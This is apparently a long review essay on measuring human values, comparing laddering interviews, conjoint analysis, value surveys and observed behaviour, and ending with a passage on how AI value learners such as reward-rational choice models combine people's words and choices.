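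The near-zero correlations for power and security have two possible explanations. People who write about power may be criticizing it, so counting their words would mismeasure their values, or they may want power but prefer not to say so on a survey. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted for words such as "not" and "very", the correlation for power rose from −0.02 to 0.04 and the one for security from 0.00 to 0.02, but the average across all ten values fell from 0.16 to 0.14. Simple negation therefore doesn't explain the low correlations, though irony, criticism and context might.

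A language model could rescore the same 767 essays without seeing the survey answers. If the average correlation rose to 0.4 or 0.5, word counting was the main reason for the low correlations. If careful human readers and a good model agreed with each other but still not with the survey, the writers had brought up different values from the ones they rated highly. Laddering should do better than the word lists in either case, because a human coder would not classify "hoping for the best" as work. An interviewer can also ask about a vague answer, but someone whom the questions never lead towards security will mention it as little as the essayists did.

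## Laddering compared with conjoint analysis and actual choices

Choices, unlike laddering interviews and essays, contain no words that a coder can match to values. A conjoint analyst can use a shopper's choices among yoghurts to estimate how much an organic label is worth to that shopper, while a laddering interviewer records how the shopper connects the label to something like health. Researchers can't use one result to confirm or contradict the other without an assumption about how values make features attractive.

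### The same choices from different values

The simplest assumption is that a feature is worth as much to a person as the values it serves:

b = Lw

Here b lists the person's part-worths, w lists the weights the person gives to values, and L is a table showing how far each feature serves each value. Conjoint analysis estimates b, laddering is meant to measure L, and value surveys are meant to measure w.

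Suppose an organic label serves health and care for nature, while a low price serves security because it leaves money for emergencies. For simplicity, health counts as a value here.

| Links (L) | Health | Care for nature | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low price | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A conjoint study gives part-worths of 2 for the label and 1 for the low price. Value weights of (2, 0, 1), in the order of the columns, fit perfectly, because the label is then worth 2 + 0 = 2 and the low price is worth 1. But weights of (0, 2, 1) fit just as well, as does any other way of dividing 2 between health and nature. More choices between the same features would make the part-worths more precise, but they would not distinguish a shopper who fears pesticide residues from one who worries about bees.

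Adding a feature that serves only one of the two values would separate them. A recycled carton does nothing for health, so it should be worth 0 to the first shopper. It should be worth 2 to the second if its link to care for nature is as strong as the label's. The analyst still has to know the links, because doubling every link to care for nature and halving that value's weight leaves every part-worth unchanged. The analyst can therefore estimate only the product of L and w from choices.

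Ladders might supply the missing links between features and values. Suppose the shopper's ladder runs from the organic label to "no pesticides" to the children's health and doesn't include nature. If the ladder is complete, the whole part-worth of 2 belongs to health. The weight for nature is then unknown rather than zero, because the shopper sees no feature in the study as serving it. If the ladder is incomplete, or if the shopper made up the link to health when the interviewer asked, the calculation assigns the part-worth to the wrong value.

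Ladders also don't show how strong a link is. Divine and Lepisto (1998) criticised laddering for this in *A Means-End Analysis of Linkages Between Bank Attributes and Consumer Values*, and estimated links from a postal survey instead. They asked 1,885 American bank customers how well banks performed on features such as staff friendliness and accurate statements, and how far using a bank gave them a sense of security, belonging, respect, importance and attachment. The share of variation that the features explained ranged from 27 per cent for attachment to 44 per cent for security. Security depended mainly on the bank's safety and reliability (a standardised coefficient of 0.27). The staff's concern for customers was among the strongest predictors of belonging (0.17) but had no significant effect on security.

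That pattern is sensible, but the percentages are probably too high. Customers who like their bank may give it good marks for everything, which would link features to values those features don't serve. The regression also produces one table of links for all 1,885 people, whereas laddering is meant to show when two customers want the same feature for different reasons.

### Part-worths without choices

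If b = Lw holds, detailed ladders should allow researchers to calculate part-worths before anyone makes a choice. Dellaert, Arentze and colleagues (2014), in *Decomposing the Utility of Complex Alternatives from Mental Representations of Decisions*, worked out how to do this. They asked 594 members of a Dutch panel to imagine that they had just moved to a new city for a job and had to plan a grocery trip, including where to shop, when to go, and whether to take a bicycle, a bus or a car. In an online version of laddering, participants then selected from ready-made lists the features they had in mind and the benefits they connected with those features. The researchers ended the chains at benefits, such as saving time or relaxation, and left out values because they regard them as stable from one decision to the next.

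To get numbers from the chains, they assume that thinking takes effort. People consider a chain only if it helps them tell the options apart by enough to justify the trouble:

activation of the benefit × strength of the links > mental cost

Activation is how strongly the person wants the benefit at that moment. On this assumption, the product on the left must be high for a chain that many people mention, so the model can estimate activations and link strengths from how often each chain appears. It then calculates a feature's part-worth by multiplying each benefit's activation by the strength of the feature's link to that benefit and adding up the results. This is b = Lw with benefits in place of values. Chain frequencies don't show whether a feature attracts people or puts them off, because people mention traffic jams as readily as short queues, so the researchers supplied the plus and minus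 signs themselves.

The results for six of the 18 benefits show what the calculation rewards.

| Benefit | Activation | Number of linked features | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time savings | 4.22 | 12 | 114.9 |
| Ease of travelling | 4.54 | 10 | 109.0 |
| Relaxation | 2.34 | 12 | 100.2 |
| Diversity in product choice | 4.41 | 4 | 27.1 |
| Health | 3.21 | 3 | 22.2 |
| Environmental protection | 1.99 | 1 | 4.3 |

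Relaxation ranks 14th in activation but third in utility, while diversity of choice ranks second in activation but 13th in utility. Dellaert and colleagues explain that a benefit's effect on utility depends on its links as well as its activation. In the published figures for all 18 benefits, utility correlates at 0.97 with the number of linked features and at 0.37 with activation. Utility is therefore close to a count of links, which depends partly on how many relevant features the researchers put on the list. At the information technology company described earlier, the number of links in a questionnaire agreed closely with rated importance, but the number of links in open interviews hardly did.

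Surprisingly, the part-worths for features imply that avoiding a crowded shop is worth 40 minutes of travel time, while lower prices are worth only seven. Participants may have cared that little about grocery prices, or price may have scored low because it connects to few of the listed benefits. A conjoint study with the same people could have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers collected no choices. They recommend the method for decisions such as which shopping centre or hospital to use, where the options rarely change and choice models are hard to estimate, but errors in the method would also be hardest to notice in those cases.

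### Whether stated reasons predict the choice

In *Incorporating Mental Representations in Discrete Choice Models of Travel Behaviour*, Arentze, Dellaert and Chorus (2013) did collect choices from people they had interviewed. The 180 participants, students at two Dutch universities, imagined a similar shopping trip, this time for groceries, clothes or both, during an internship in an unfamiliar city. The researchers invented the city so that nobody could rely on a routine.

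In a form of laddering with open questions, an interviewer traced each student's path from the decision through features of the options to benefits. The interviewer coded the answers during the conversation from a list that the student couldn't see, and checked each interpretation with the student. The students said how they would travel only after this, and about two-thirds chose the bicycle.

The researchers compared two models of these choices. The first used only the popularity of each form of transport and whether the trip was just for clothes. The second also used the links that each student had mentioned, and it fitted the choices much better, with an adjusted fit of 0.414 rather than 0.283 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the published figures, the first model gave the option that a student actually chose an average probability of 46 per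 cent, and the second gave it 58 per cent (both geometric means). Guessing among three options would give 33 per cent.

The individual results are also plausible. Students who mentioned carrying capacity leaned towards the car, and those who mentioned exercise leaned strongly towards the bicycle. Those who were concerned about cost leaned towards the bus, which Dutch students could use for free. When the trip was only for clothes, the share choosing the car fell from 29 to 23 per cent. In the model, carrying capacity accounted for this drop, since it matters less without heavy bags of groceries.

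This is the best evidence here that what people say in a laddering interview is related to what they choose, but the improvement is probably exaggerated. The larger model had 16 more parameters, and the researchers measured its fit on the same 180 choices they had used to estimate it. Only about ten students chose the bus, far too few to estimate how eight considerations affect the appeal of buses. For two of the eight, nobody who mentioned the consideration took the bus, so the estimate diverged to minus infinity. A fairer test would have been to predict the choices of students whose data had not been used to estimate the model.

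The simple model was also easy to beat. A student who says exercise matters will probably cycle, and a single question about which features matter might have revealed that. To show that the upper part of the ladder adds anything, Arentze and colleagues would have needed a third model that used the features people mentioned but ignored the benefits behind them. The same people gave both ladders and choices, but every student saw the same journey times and costs. This was therefore not a conjoint study, and the data can't show how much any student would have valued a faster bus.

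Le Page, Cox and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the predictive value of means-end-chain theory*, compared the levels of the ladder. They had 58 middle-aged Australian women write ladders about cooking three meat products, then turned the chains into a questionnaire for 247 women. The questionnaire also covered habit, moral obligation and other predictors from rival theories of behaviour. The chains were an important predictor of the women's attitudes but explained little of the variation in what they said they cooked. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the least abstract parts of the chains predicted best. The researchers concluded that means-end theory needs rethinking, because it seems to take people beyond what they are aware of in their own behaviour.

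Weaker predictions higher up the ladder are less of a problem for means-end theory than they appear, because the theory itself implies that the bottom rungs should predict best. Suppose that values affect which consequences people want, that these consequences affect which features they like, and that these features affect what they cook. If each step has a correlation of 0.7, and each rung affects cooking only through the rungs below it, cooking will correlate 0.7 with liking the features, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with wanting the consequences, and 0.34 with holding the value. The value then explains about 12 per cent of the variation in cooking and the features explain 49 per cent, even though the value started the chain.

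The weak link to behaviour is a more serious problem for laddering as a guide to choice. However, a woman may like lamb but seldom cook it because it is expensive or her children won't eat it. The questionnaire also used other women's chains, so many respondents were judging reasons they would not have given themselves.

### Housing and the missing links

Researchers can also use b = Lw in the other direction. They measure how much people care about each value and how far they believe each option serves it, then predict the choice. *The Explanatory Power of Values in Preference Judgements* (Perkins and Reynolds, 1988) presented its analysis of preferences as a validation of the means-end approach. Lindberg, Gärling and Montgomery (1989), in *Belief-value structures as determinants of consumer behaviour*, treated beliefs and values together as the basis of housing preferences and choices.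 *The role of beliefs and values in prediction of consumer choices*, a paper from the market research association ESOMAR, reports highly significant predictions for several kinds of choice from a fairly small number of values. These predictions were very unlikely to be luck, but significance doesn't measure how accurate they were. The paper also reports difficulty in finding relevant values that don't overlap. If health and care for nature always rise and fall together, researchers can't tell from the model which one led people to choose a yoghurt.

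In *What is the worth of values in guiding residential preferences and choices?*, Jansen (2012) measured people's values but not the beliefs that link those values to housing options. In telephone interviews, Dutch residents, nearly all with at least an average income, rated 29 values from Schwartz's survey as guiding principles in housing. Jansen had reworded some to fit the subject, so that "world peace", for example, became "a dwelling environment at peace". The 930 people who would move for the right home described what they wanted, and 667 who would not move described the home they had. Jansen then tested whether values predicted five housing characteristics, such as renting or owning and a quiet or a lively neighbourhood, after allowing for age, education, income and similar factors. Values improved the predictions only slightly, if at all.

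Jansen's example suggests one reason. One person might choose a flat for privacy, because passers-by can't look in through the windows, while another chooses a flat in the same building for an exciting life in the city centre. Others who value privacy may prefer a detached house because it has no neighbours behind the wall. Suppose privacy matters equally to everyone who rates it highly, but 60 per cent of them think a flat offers more of it and 40 per cent think a house does. The average effect of valuing privacy on choosing a flat is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the size of its effect on any one person. A survey would greatly understate the importance of privacy even if it guided every one of these people. Ladders could correct this by showing which home each person connects with privacy, so housing would be a good subject for a study combining the two methods.

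The choice of values may also have weakened the results. Fifteen housing researchers rated a list of 56 values, and Jansen kept the 29 they considered most important. Values that almost everyone considers important in a home, such as family security, do little to distinguish people who want a flat from people who want a house. Controlling for age and income first also removes any influence of values that differ by age or income. Actual homes reflect values less directly than preferences do, because they also depend on what was for sale and what the household could afford. The data on preferences and actual homes came from different people, so the study can't show how far a person's home differs from what they wanted.

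None of these studies used purchase records. The students chose imaginary journeys, and the Australian women and the Dutch residents reported their own behaviour. *An attempt to extend means-end theory* (Manyiwa, 2003) argued that researchers should start from what people actually chose instead of using their thoughts about products as a substitute for behaviour. Manyiwa's case study of food choices in British families found that choices could be linked to values in this way, mostly through links between adjacent levels of the ladder. But people interviewed about a past choice already know what they have to justify, a weakness that the Dutch transport interviews partly avoided.

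### Reasons invented after the choice

The best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, shoppers cited qualities of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

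Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and instead explain it using common ideas about why people behave that way. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Respondents in a laddering interview could likewise be drawing on general knowledge rather than insight into their own motives, since anyone can guess that people choose weaker drinks at parties to stay sober and fit in.

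Experiments on choice blindness show that people can explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

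The same group repeated the trick in a supermarket for *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), where 180 shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas. The shoppers noticed at most a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The problem also affects questionnaires. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), the researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues. Of the 160 participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) mentions persistent doubts about whether the values people report affect what they do at all.

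Several replies limit what these experiments show. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that people can't be expected to report a cause that shows up only when researchers compare groups. No single shopper could see that stockings on the right were chosen more often. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, suggest that the shoppers went along the row and kept the latest pair if it seemed at least as good as the one before. A shopper who then said that the last pair had the better knit would be honestly reporting a mistaken judgement. The position would have affected the choice only by determining which pair came last.

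Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report fairly well what they were attending to while they did something, but have to guess when asked to explain it in general terms. This supports Reynolds and Gutman's practice of asking respondents to recall a particular party, and it suggests that the lower rungs of a ladder are more trustworthy than the upper ones. For example, a drinker may well remember wanting to stay sober, but the sense of belonging is more likely to be an inference.

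The transport study also counts against the version of the objection that says the students merely repeated common ideas about why people cycle. If they had, they would all have given similar reasons, and those reasons could not have predicted who would cycle and who would drive. But the students knew their options during the interview. Some may have settled on the bicycle at once and then thought of reasons that suited it, or chosen it later to be consistent with what they had just said about exercise. Arentze and colleagues themselves question whether people can retrieve motives that operate below awareness.

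Choice blindness experiments mostly involve small decisions between unfamiliar options. A vegan would presumably notice a swap between tofu and beef. An invented reason can also contain a real value. A shopper who praises the natural taste of a jam she rejected is wrong about the reason for her choice, but she may still care about natural food. In terms of b = Lw, invented reasons distort the links more than the list of values, so they are a bigger problem for explaining a purchase than for finding out what matters to a person.

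Reasons that people invent for their choices may later become true. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose again between the same faces after the swaps. Participants became more likely to pick the face they had been tricked into believing they preferred. A respondent who tells an interviewer that weak drinks help her to belong may remember that reason when she chooses a drink at the next party. Researchers who record purchases after a laddering interview could therefore find agreement that the interview itself produced.

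### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A company that wants to forecast next month's yoghurt sales needs only the part-worths. The two shoppers in the earlier example behave identically, so knowing that one cares about health and the other about nature would not improve the forecast. Their purchases last month would probably predict sales even better than the part-worths, but would not explain why they bought the yoghurt.

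The explanation matters when something changes the links. Suppose both shoppers choose between an organic yoghurt and a cheaper ordinary one. With part-worths of 2 for the label and 1 for the low price, the logit formula gives each of them a 73 per cent chance of choosing organic. Then both read a convincing report that organic yoghurt is no healthier than the ordinary kind. The label's part-worth drops to 0 for the shopper who bought organic for health, and her chance of choosing it falls to 27 per cent, while the chance for the shopper who bought it for nature stays at 73 per cent. A model based only on their past choices would predict the same chance for both, so it would be wrong about at least one.

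An account of people's choices can therefore predict them well without explaining them, or the reverse. The transport model might fit well because students who like cycling also like to talk about exercise, even if exercise isn't why they cycle. The meat chains might describe why women like certain meals but still predict little, because what they cook most evenings depends on habit and the family budget.

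An experiment could test the links directly. Researchers would ladder several hundred buyers of organic yoghurt, wait a few weeks, and then give a random half of them the report about health. Among those who read it, buyers whose ladders led to health should switch to the cheaper yoghurt far more often than buyers whose ladders led to nature. Buyers who didn't read it should show no such difference. If both kinds of buyer switched equally often after reading the report, their ladders would be poor evidence of why they bought organic yoghurt, even if the ladders had accurately predicted who bought it.

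## Value surveys compared with behaviour

If values guide people's lives, someone who rates tradition 7 on Schwartz's survey should live differently from someone who rates it 0. Researchers have usually tested this by asking the same people what they do, which is the weakest kind of evidence. Reports from someone else, such as a partner or teacher, are better, and reports made within minutes of the behaviour depend less on memory. Choices with money at stake are the strongest evidence, although most experiments record only one or two per person.

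### What people report about themselves

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, chose everyday behaviours that each of the ten values should promote, such as observing traditional holidays for tradition, and asked people how often they did them. Stimulation and tradition correlated strongly with their behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction correlated moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence marginally. Young and West (2010), in *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, report that the strongest correlations between a value and the total of its behaviours were above 0.62. The participants were a convenience sample of undergraduates.

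A correlation of 0.62 is nearly as high as some of those between two value surveys, partly because both kinds of comparison ask people similar questions twice. Rating respect for tradition, for example, is close to reporting how often one observes traditions. People also like to appear consistent. Citing earlier research, the introduction to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors* gives this as a reason why values match self-reported behaviour more closely than they match real behaviour or other people's reports.

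In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) avoided the first problem by using acts that nobody had picked to express values. They asked 703 Poles how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, from washing dishes to going to a casino. About two weeks later, the same people filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Most correlations between acts and values were weak, including some between acts and the values they would seem to express.

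| Act | Value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Listened to a religious programme | Tradition | 0.37 |
| Bought a book | Self-direction (thought) | 0.32 |
| Became intoxicated | Hedonism | 0.26 |
| Changed a habit for the environment's sake | Universalism (nature) | 0.25 |
| Tried something completely new | Stimulation | 0.17 |
| Donated money to charity | Universalism (concern for others) | 0.05 |
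| Volunteered for a club or organisation | Benevolence (caring) | 0.04 |

*Correlations allow for age and gender and use value scores corrected for each person's average.*

The last two rows are surprising. Giving to charity was most closely related to valuing tradition and the security of society (0.13 each), and hardly related to concern for others. Most of the sample was Catholic, so some of the donations may have gone to church collections. Using public transport was more closely related to caring for others (0.11) than volunteering was.

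Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the value came before the behaviour. Young and West surveyed 2,196 Scottish pupils aged 15 and questioned 1,256 of them again at 18 or 19. At 15, pupils were 17 to 67 per cent more likely to smoke, drink or use drugs regularly for each standard deviation increase in anti-authority values. But after the researchers adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and their smoking, drinking and drug use at 15, only two of eight values were linked to later use, and both links were marginal. This adjustment somewhat understates any influence of values, because it also removes whatever effect they had already had by 15. The items also mixed values with social attitudes ("It is a privilege to be Scottish") and were not a standard survey.

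### Reports by others and reports in the moment

According to Young and West, the association between values and behaviour in Bardi and Schwartz's research remained strong when partners or peers described the students' behaviour. This is important support for the survey, because a student's wish to appear consistent can't influence a form that somebody else fills in. Some shared influence remains, however, because a partner knows how the student likes to be seen and may have often heard the student talk about the importance of, for example, tradition.

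Other studies rely on teachers, who are more distant observers. In *The Contribution of Peer Values to Children's Values and Behavior*, Benish-Weisman, Oreg and Berson used value ratings from 15,008 children and teachers' reports on the behaviour of 3,476 of them. Classmates' values were related to changes in a child's own values and, through those changes, to the behaviour the teacher reported. This was true of all but self-transcendence values, which include benevolence. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) followed younger pupils over four rounds and found that kinds of behaviour on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle tended not to occur together, as is true of the values. That supports the circle, although behaviour could have this structure even if children's value ratings were poor predictors of how each child behaved.

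To get closer to behaviour as it happened, Skimina and colleagues asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. The 9,416 reported acts were related to these momentary ratings in sensible ways. But the ratings measure what Skimina and colleagues call value states, whereas surveys are meant to measure lasting priorities, or value traits. Someone may say that caring for others mattered while they were feeding a baby and still rate it below achievement in general. The momentary ratings therefore show which activities people connect with a value, much as the lower rungs of a ladder do, but they don't show whether people's general priorities predict how they spend the day.

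### Games played for money

An experimenter can give everyone the same options and payoffs, which removes much of what obscures values in daily life. *Value Priorities and Behavior* (Schwartz, 1996) describes an experiment in which 90 students at the Hebrew University filled in Schwartz's value survey and then divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. They could keep 2.5 shekels and give 2, keep 3 (a little over a dollar) and give 1, or keep 2.5 and give nothing. The first option is the cooperative one. Two students who both chose it ended up with 4.5 shekels each, while two who both kept 3 ended up with 4.

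Cooperation correlated 0.38 with benevolence, 0.32 with universalism and −0.37 with power. The six values that Schwartz expected to matter had a multiple correlation of 0.53 with the choice and accounted for 28 per cent of its variance. Some of that is due to chance, because there were six predictors and 90 people. The usual adjustment reduces the figure to about 23 per cent, which is still high for a single act.

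The combination of benevolence and power mattered more than either value alone. Among students who were above the median on benevolence and below it on power, 87 per cent cooperated. In the other three groups, including students who rated both values highly, between 35 and 43 per cent did. Two of those groups had only 14 members, so their percentages are rough. Based on the published figures, predicting that only the first group would cooperate is correct for about 70 per cent of the students, compared with 55 per cent for predicting that everyone would.

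However, the students had rated their values minutes earlier, and someone who has just marked "helpful" as supremely important may feel awkward about keeping the extra half shekel. A gap of a few weeks would have made the result more convincing.

Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues (2013), in *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions*, pooled 41 samples totalling 1,289 people from China, Finland, Germany, Israel and the West Bank who had played various games for money. Because 39 of the samples were unpublished, journals' preference for positive results can have had little effect on the findings. Values, especially universalism, predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They also predicted how much people returned in the trust game, where one player sends money, the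 experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back.

Values did not predict how much the first player sent, or behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. Lönnqvist and colleagues explain the difference by the motives each choice can have. Returning money to a stranger costs the player and brings no reward, so it has one obvious motive. Sending money may be kindness or an investment, and a fair ultimatum offer may come from a sense of justice or fear of refusal. The researchers call such choices value-ambivalent, because people with opposite values can make the same one. In a second study, of 56 people, they tested the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. They expected this choice to reflect values strongly, and it did.

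A further experiment, *Do Human Values Explain Economic Behavior?*, found that Schwartz's values helped to explain choices in games with other people, but not choices between lotteries or between money now and money later. The lottery result is surprising, because people who rate daring highly might be expected to take more risks. The survey values seem most useful for explaining choices that affect someone else.

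### Why a single act is hard to predict

Tao and Au explain in PsyPost's *Homo economicus vs homo sociologicus* (2014) that helping is hard to interpret because it can express altruism, an expectation of a favour in return, or a wish to avoid punishment. The same value can also lead some people towards an act and others away from it, as privacy did with flats in the housing example. Two values can also relate to the same act in opposite ways. In the Polish data, getting drunk correlated 0.26 with hedonism and −0.19 with obeying rules.

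Circumstances also affect whether people act on a value. A person who rates benevolence highly is, according to Skimina and colleagues, especially sensitive to situations that call for kindness, but may go all day without meeting one. Behaviour also depends on what people expect of others. In *The added value of perceived values*, players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when the researchers told them that their partner cared about self-transcendence values, although the players' own values had not changed.

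People may not act on their values when doing so costs too much. Cooperating in Schwartz's game cost half a shekel. If it had cost 500, hardly any student would have cooperated, whatever their survey scores, and the correlation between benevolence and cooperation would have shrunk towards zero. Much of daily life, such as washing the dishes every evening, involves no weighing up of values. Schwartz suggests that values may play little part unless they conflict, and that habit is otherwise enough.

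Social norms have a similar effect, and Bardi and Schwartz think they explain why some values were so weakly linked to behaviour. Nearly everyone keeps promises to friends, including people who would rather not, because friends expect it. This leaves little variation for benevolence scores to predict. If 95 per cent of people do something, a yes-or-no record of it can't correlate above about 0.47 with an underlying value, even if the value determines who the other 5 per cent are. By contrast, few people feel obliged to seek out excitement, so the people who seek it are mostly the ones who want it.

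Schwartz compared the values of 769 Israelis with the party they said they had voted for. Tradition averaged 5.49 among supporters of religious parties and 2.45 among supporters of the most liberal ones. Security ratings didn't differ significantly between religious and liberal parties, although several parties stood for order and protection, probably because Israelis across the political spectrum rated security unusually highly. Predicting votes from values gave the right party out of eight for 51 per cent of voters, compared with 40 per cent for naming the largest party every time.

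### Adding acts together

Many of these influences differ from one act to the next. A person may give nothing on Monday because they have no cash, and something on Friday because a friend is collecting. Over many occasions these influences tend to cancel out, while the person's values affect each act in the same direction.

If each act correlates r with a value, and the acts correlate c with each other on average, the total of k acts correlates with the value at

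R = kr / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

Suppose each act has a correlation r of 0.15 with the value, and any two acts have a correlation c of 0.10 with each other. The total of n standardised acts then correlates nr/√(n + n(n − 1)c) with the value, which is 0.34 for ten acts and 0.44 for 50. This correlation can never exceed r/√c, or 0.47, because the acts also share causes unrelated to the value. For example, someone on a low income will give less to charity on every occasion, and counting more occasions won't remove that effect.

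In the Polish data, the ten acts most closely related to self-direction in thought, most of them to do with books, art and learning, had an average correlation of 0.27 with that value when taken one at a time, but their total had a correlation of 0.45. Across all 19 values, the average correlation for such totals was 0.32.

That average is too favourable because Skimina and colleagues chose the ten acts that correlated most with each value in the same sample. With 703 people and 209 acts, the ten largest correlations would average about 0.09 in size even if the value had no connection with any of the acts. The total of ten such acts would correlate about 0.28 with the value if the acts were unrelated to each other, and about 0.20 if the average correlation between them (c) were 0.10. The results for tradition and self-direction are well above what chance can produce. For personal security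 (0.28) or tolerance (0.25), much of the apparent link may come from the selection. Skimina and colleagues could have measured how much by choosing the acts in one half of the sample and adding them up in the other half.

Studies that choose the acts beforehand don't have this problem. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of 19 values correlated more strongly with their own set of behaviours than with any of the other 18 sets, compared with one expected by chance. The acts were chosen to resemble the values, so overlap in content again contributed to the result.

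### Values for one kind of choice

Researchers can also predict behaviour better by asking about values in a single area of life. In *Food Values*, Jayson Lusk and Brian Briggeman (2009) used best-worst scaling to measure how much 11 considerations matter to Americans when they buy food. On average, safety, nutrition, taste and price ranked near the top, and fairness, tradition and origin near the bottom. People's scores were related to both their stated and their revealed preferences for organic food.

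Such a scale should predict choices better than the survey of guiding principles, because "naturalness" is only a step or two away from an organic label, and by the arithmetic of the previous section, each step removed from the chain should strengthen the prediction. But most of these items are not values in Schwartz's sense. A high score for price may come from a tight budget, and it is little guide to what the shopper would do with the money saved. Jansen's housing study also showed that narrowing a survey's topic does not guarantee good predictions.

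### Whether the survey or the behaviour is at fault

Critics of value surveys can make a strong case from benevolence. People all over the world rate it near the top of their priorities, yet in Bardi and Schwartz's studies it was only marginally related to what participants said they did, and in Poland it was almost unrelated to volunteering. If anything, relying on self-reports should have made the link look stronger. Perhaps people who rate helpfulness highly are describing the person they would like to be. Blaming norms for the weak link could also become a way to dismiss any evidence against the survey.

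If norms hide the influence of benevolence, it should reappear where people can be selfish without their friends finding out. The money game comes close to testing this, because Schwartz's students were dealing with an unnamed partner. Benevolence predicted their choice better than any other value did. A rating that only expressed an ideal self would not be expected to predict the choice so well, unless the students were still trying to match the answers they had just given on the form.

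The case against using behaviour to measure values starts with the trust game. The same people's values predicted how much they returned but not how much they sent, so a researcher who knew only how much they sent would have learned almost nothing about their values. Studies with much larger samples support this case. Joyal-Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, analysed four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries, with measures of traits and motives as well as values. Concern for others was very consistently associated with more helpful behaviour and attitudes and with less harmful ones. Self-focused motives tended to be associated with both helpful and harmful ones, so a generous act is compatible with ambition as well as kindness. For this reason, the meta-analysis *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* reverses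 the usual procedure and uses people's values to work out what motivates helping and harming.

This argument also goes too far if it treats every act that doesn't match the survey as ambiguous, because then no behaviour could show that a rating is wrong. Lönnqvist and colleagues' distinction is useful because it specifies which choices should reflect values. Their dictator game tested the distinction, but only weakly, because it had just 56 participants.

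We should mostly expect a weak correlation between a value survey and a single act, even when the survey is sound and the act is recorded accurately. At a correlation of 0.15, the value and the act share about 2 per cent of their variance, so neither predicts the other well. A low correlation would count against a survey if it involved many acts taken together, observed by someone else, where people had a real choice. On present evidence, survey ratings of tradition and stimulation agree well with behaviour, at least when people who know the respondent report that behaviour. The encouraging result for benevolence comes from 90 students making one choice with about a dollar at stake. Security has no comparable result, and it also showed the worst agreement when researchers compared essays and life stories with surveys.

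## Which signals an AI system should trust when learning values

A value learner is an AI system that uses people's words, ratings or choices to estimate what they value. When these signals conflict, a psychologist can report the conflict, but a system that acts on someone's behalf has to choose which signal to follow. An AI shopping assistant, for example, must order either the organic yoghurt its user praises or the cheap one she usually buys.

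Most AI systems that learn values have so far relied on people's choices. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79 per cent never explained what they meant by values. The 82 per cent figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the researchers found the papers through citations of four well-known works, mostly about learning from human preferences. In the usual training method, people compare two answers from a chatbot, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly.

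### Treating every signal as a choice

Later attempts to combine signals build on an idea from robotics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that a robot should treat almost anything a person does or says as a choice that tends to favour what the person wants:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here c is what the person did, and r(c) is how much they want the outcome it leads to. The sum runs over everything they could have done, including c. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the option they want most. With two options, this is the logit model from conjoint analysis.

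The formula also covers signals that don't look like choices. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should conclude that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Someone who says "Avoid the rug" chose that instruction from many they could have given. A row of shoes by the door is also evidence, because someone made the effort to line them up.

A learner combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose it thinks a shopper is equally likely to be motivated by her health or by concern for nature. She buys organic yoghurt, which is equally probable under either motive, so the odds don't change. Then she mentions pesticides, and the learner considers that remark three times as likely from someone who cares about health. The probability that health is her motive rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A second remark of the same strength raises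 it to 90 per cent.

The last step is correct only if the two remarks are independent, given what she values. If she is repeating herself, the learner should stay at 75 per cent. The formula also assumes that every signal reflects the same wants, so it treats a survey answer about ideals and a purchase made in a hurry as two noisy measurements of those wants.

The learner also needs to know which options the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about these options can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, a learner that assumes the person chose to leave out every value missing from a laddering interview will underrate those values, as the language model did with a month of chat.

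### Reactions, clicks and stated wishes

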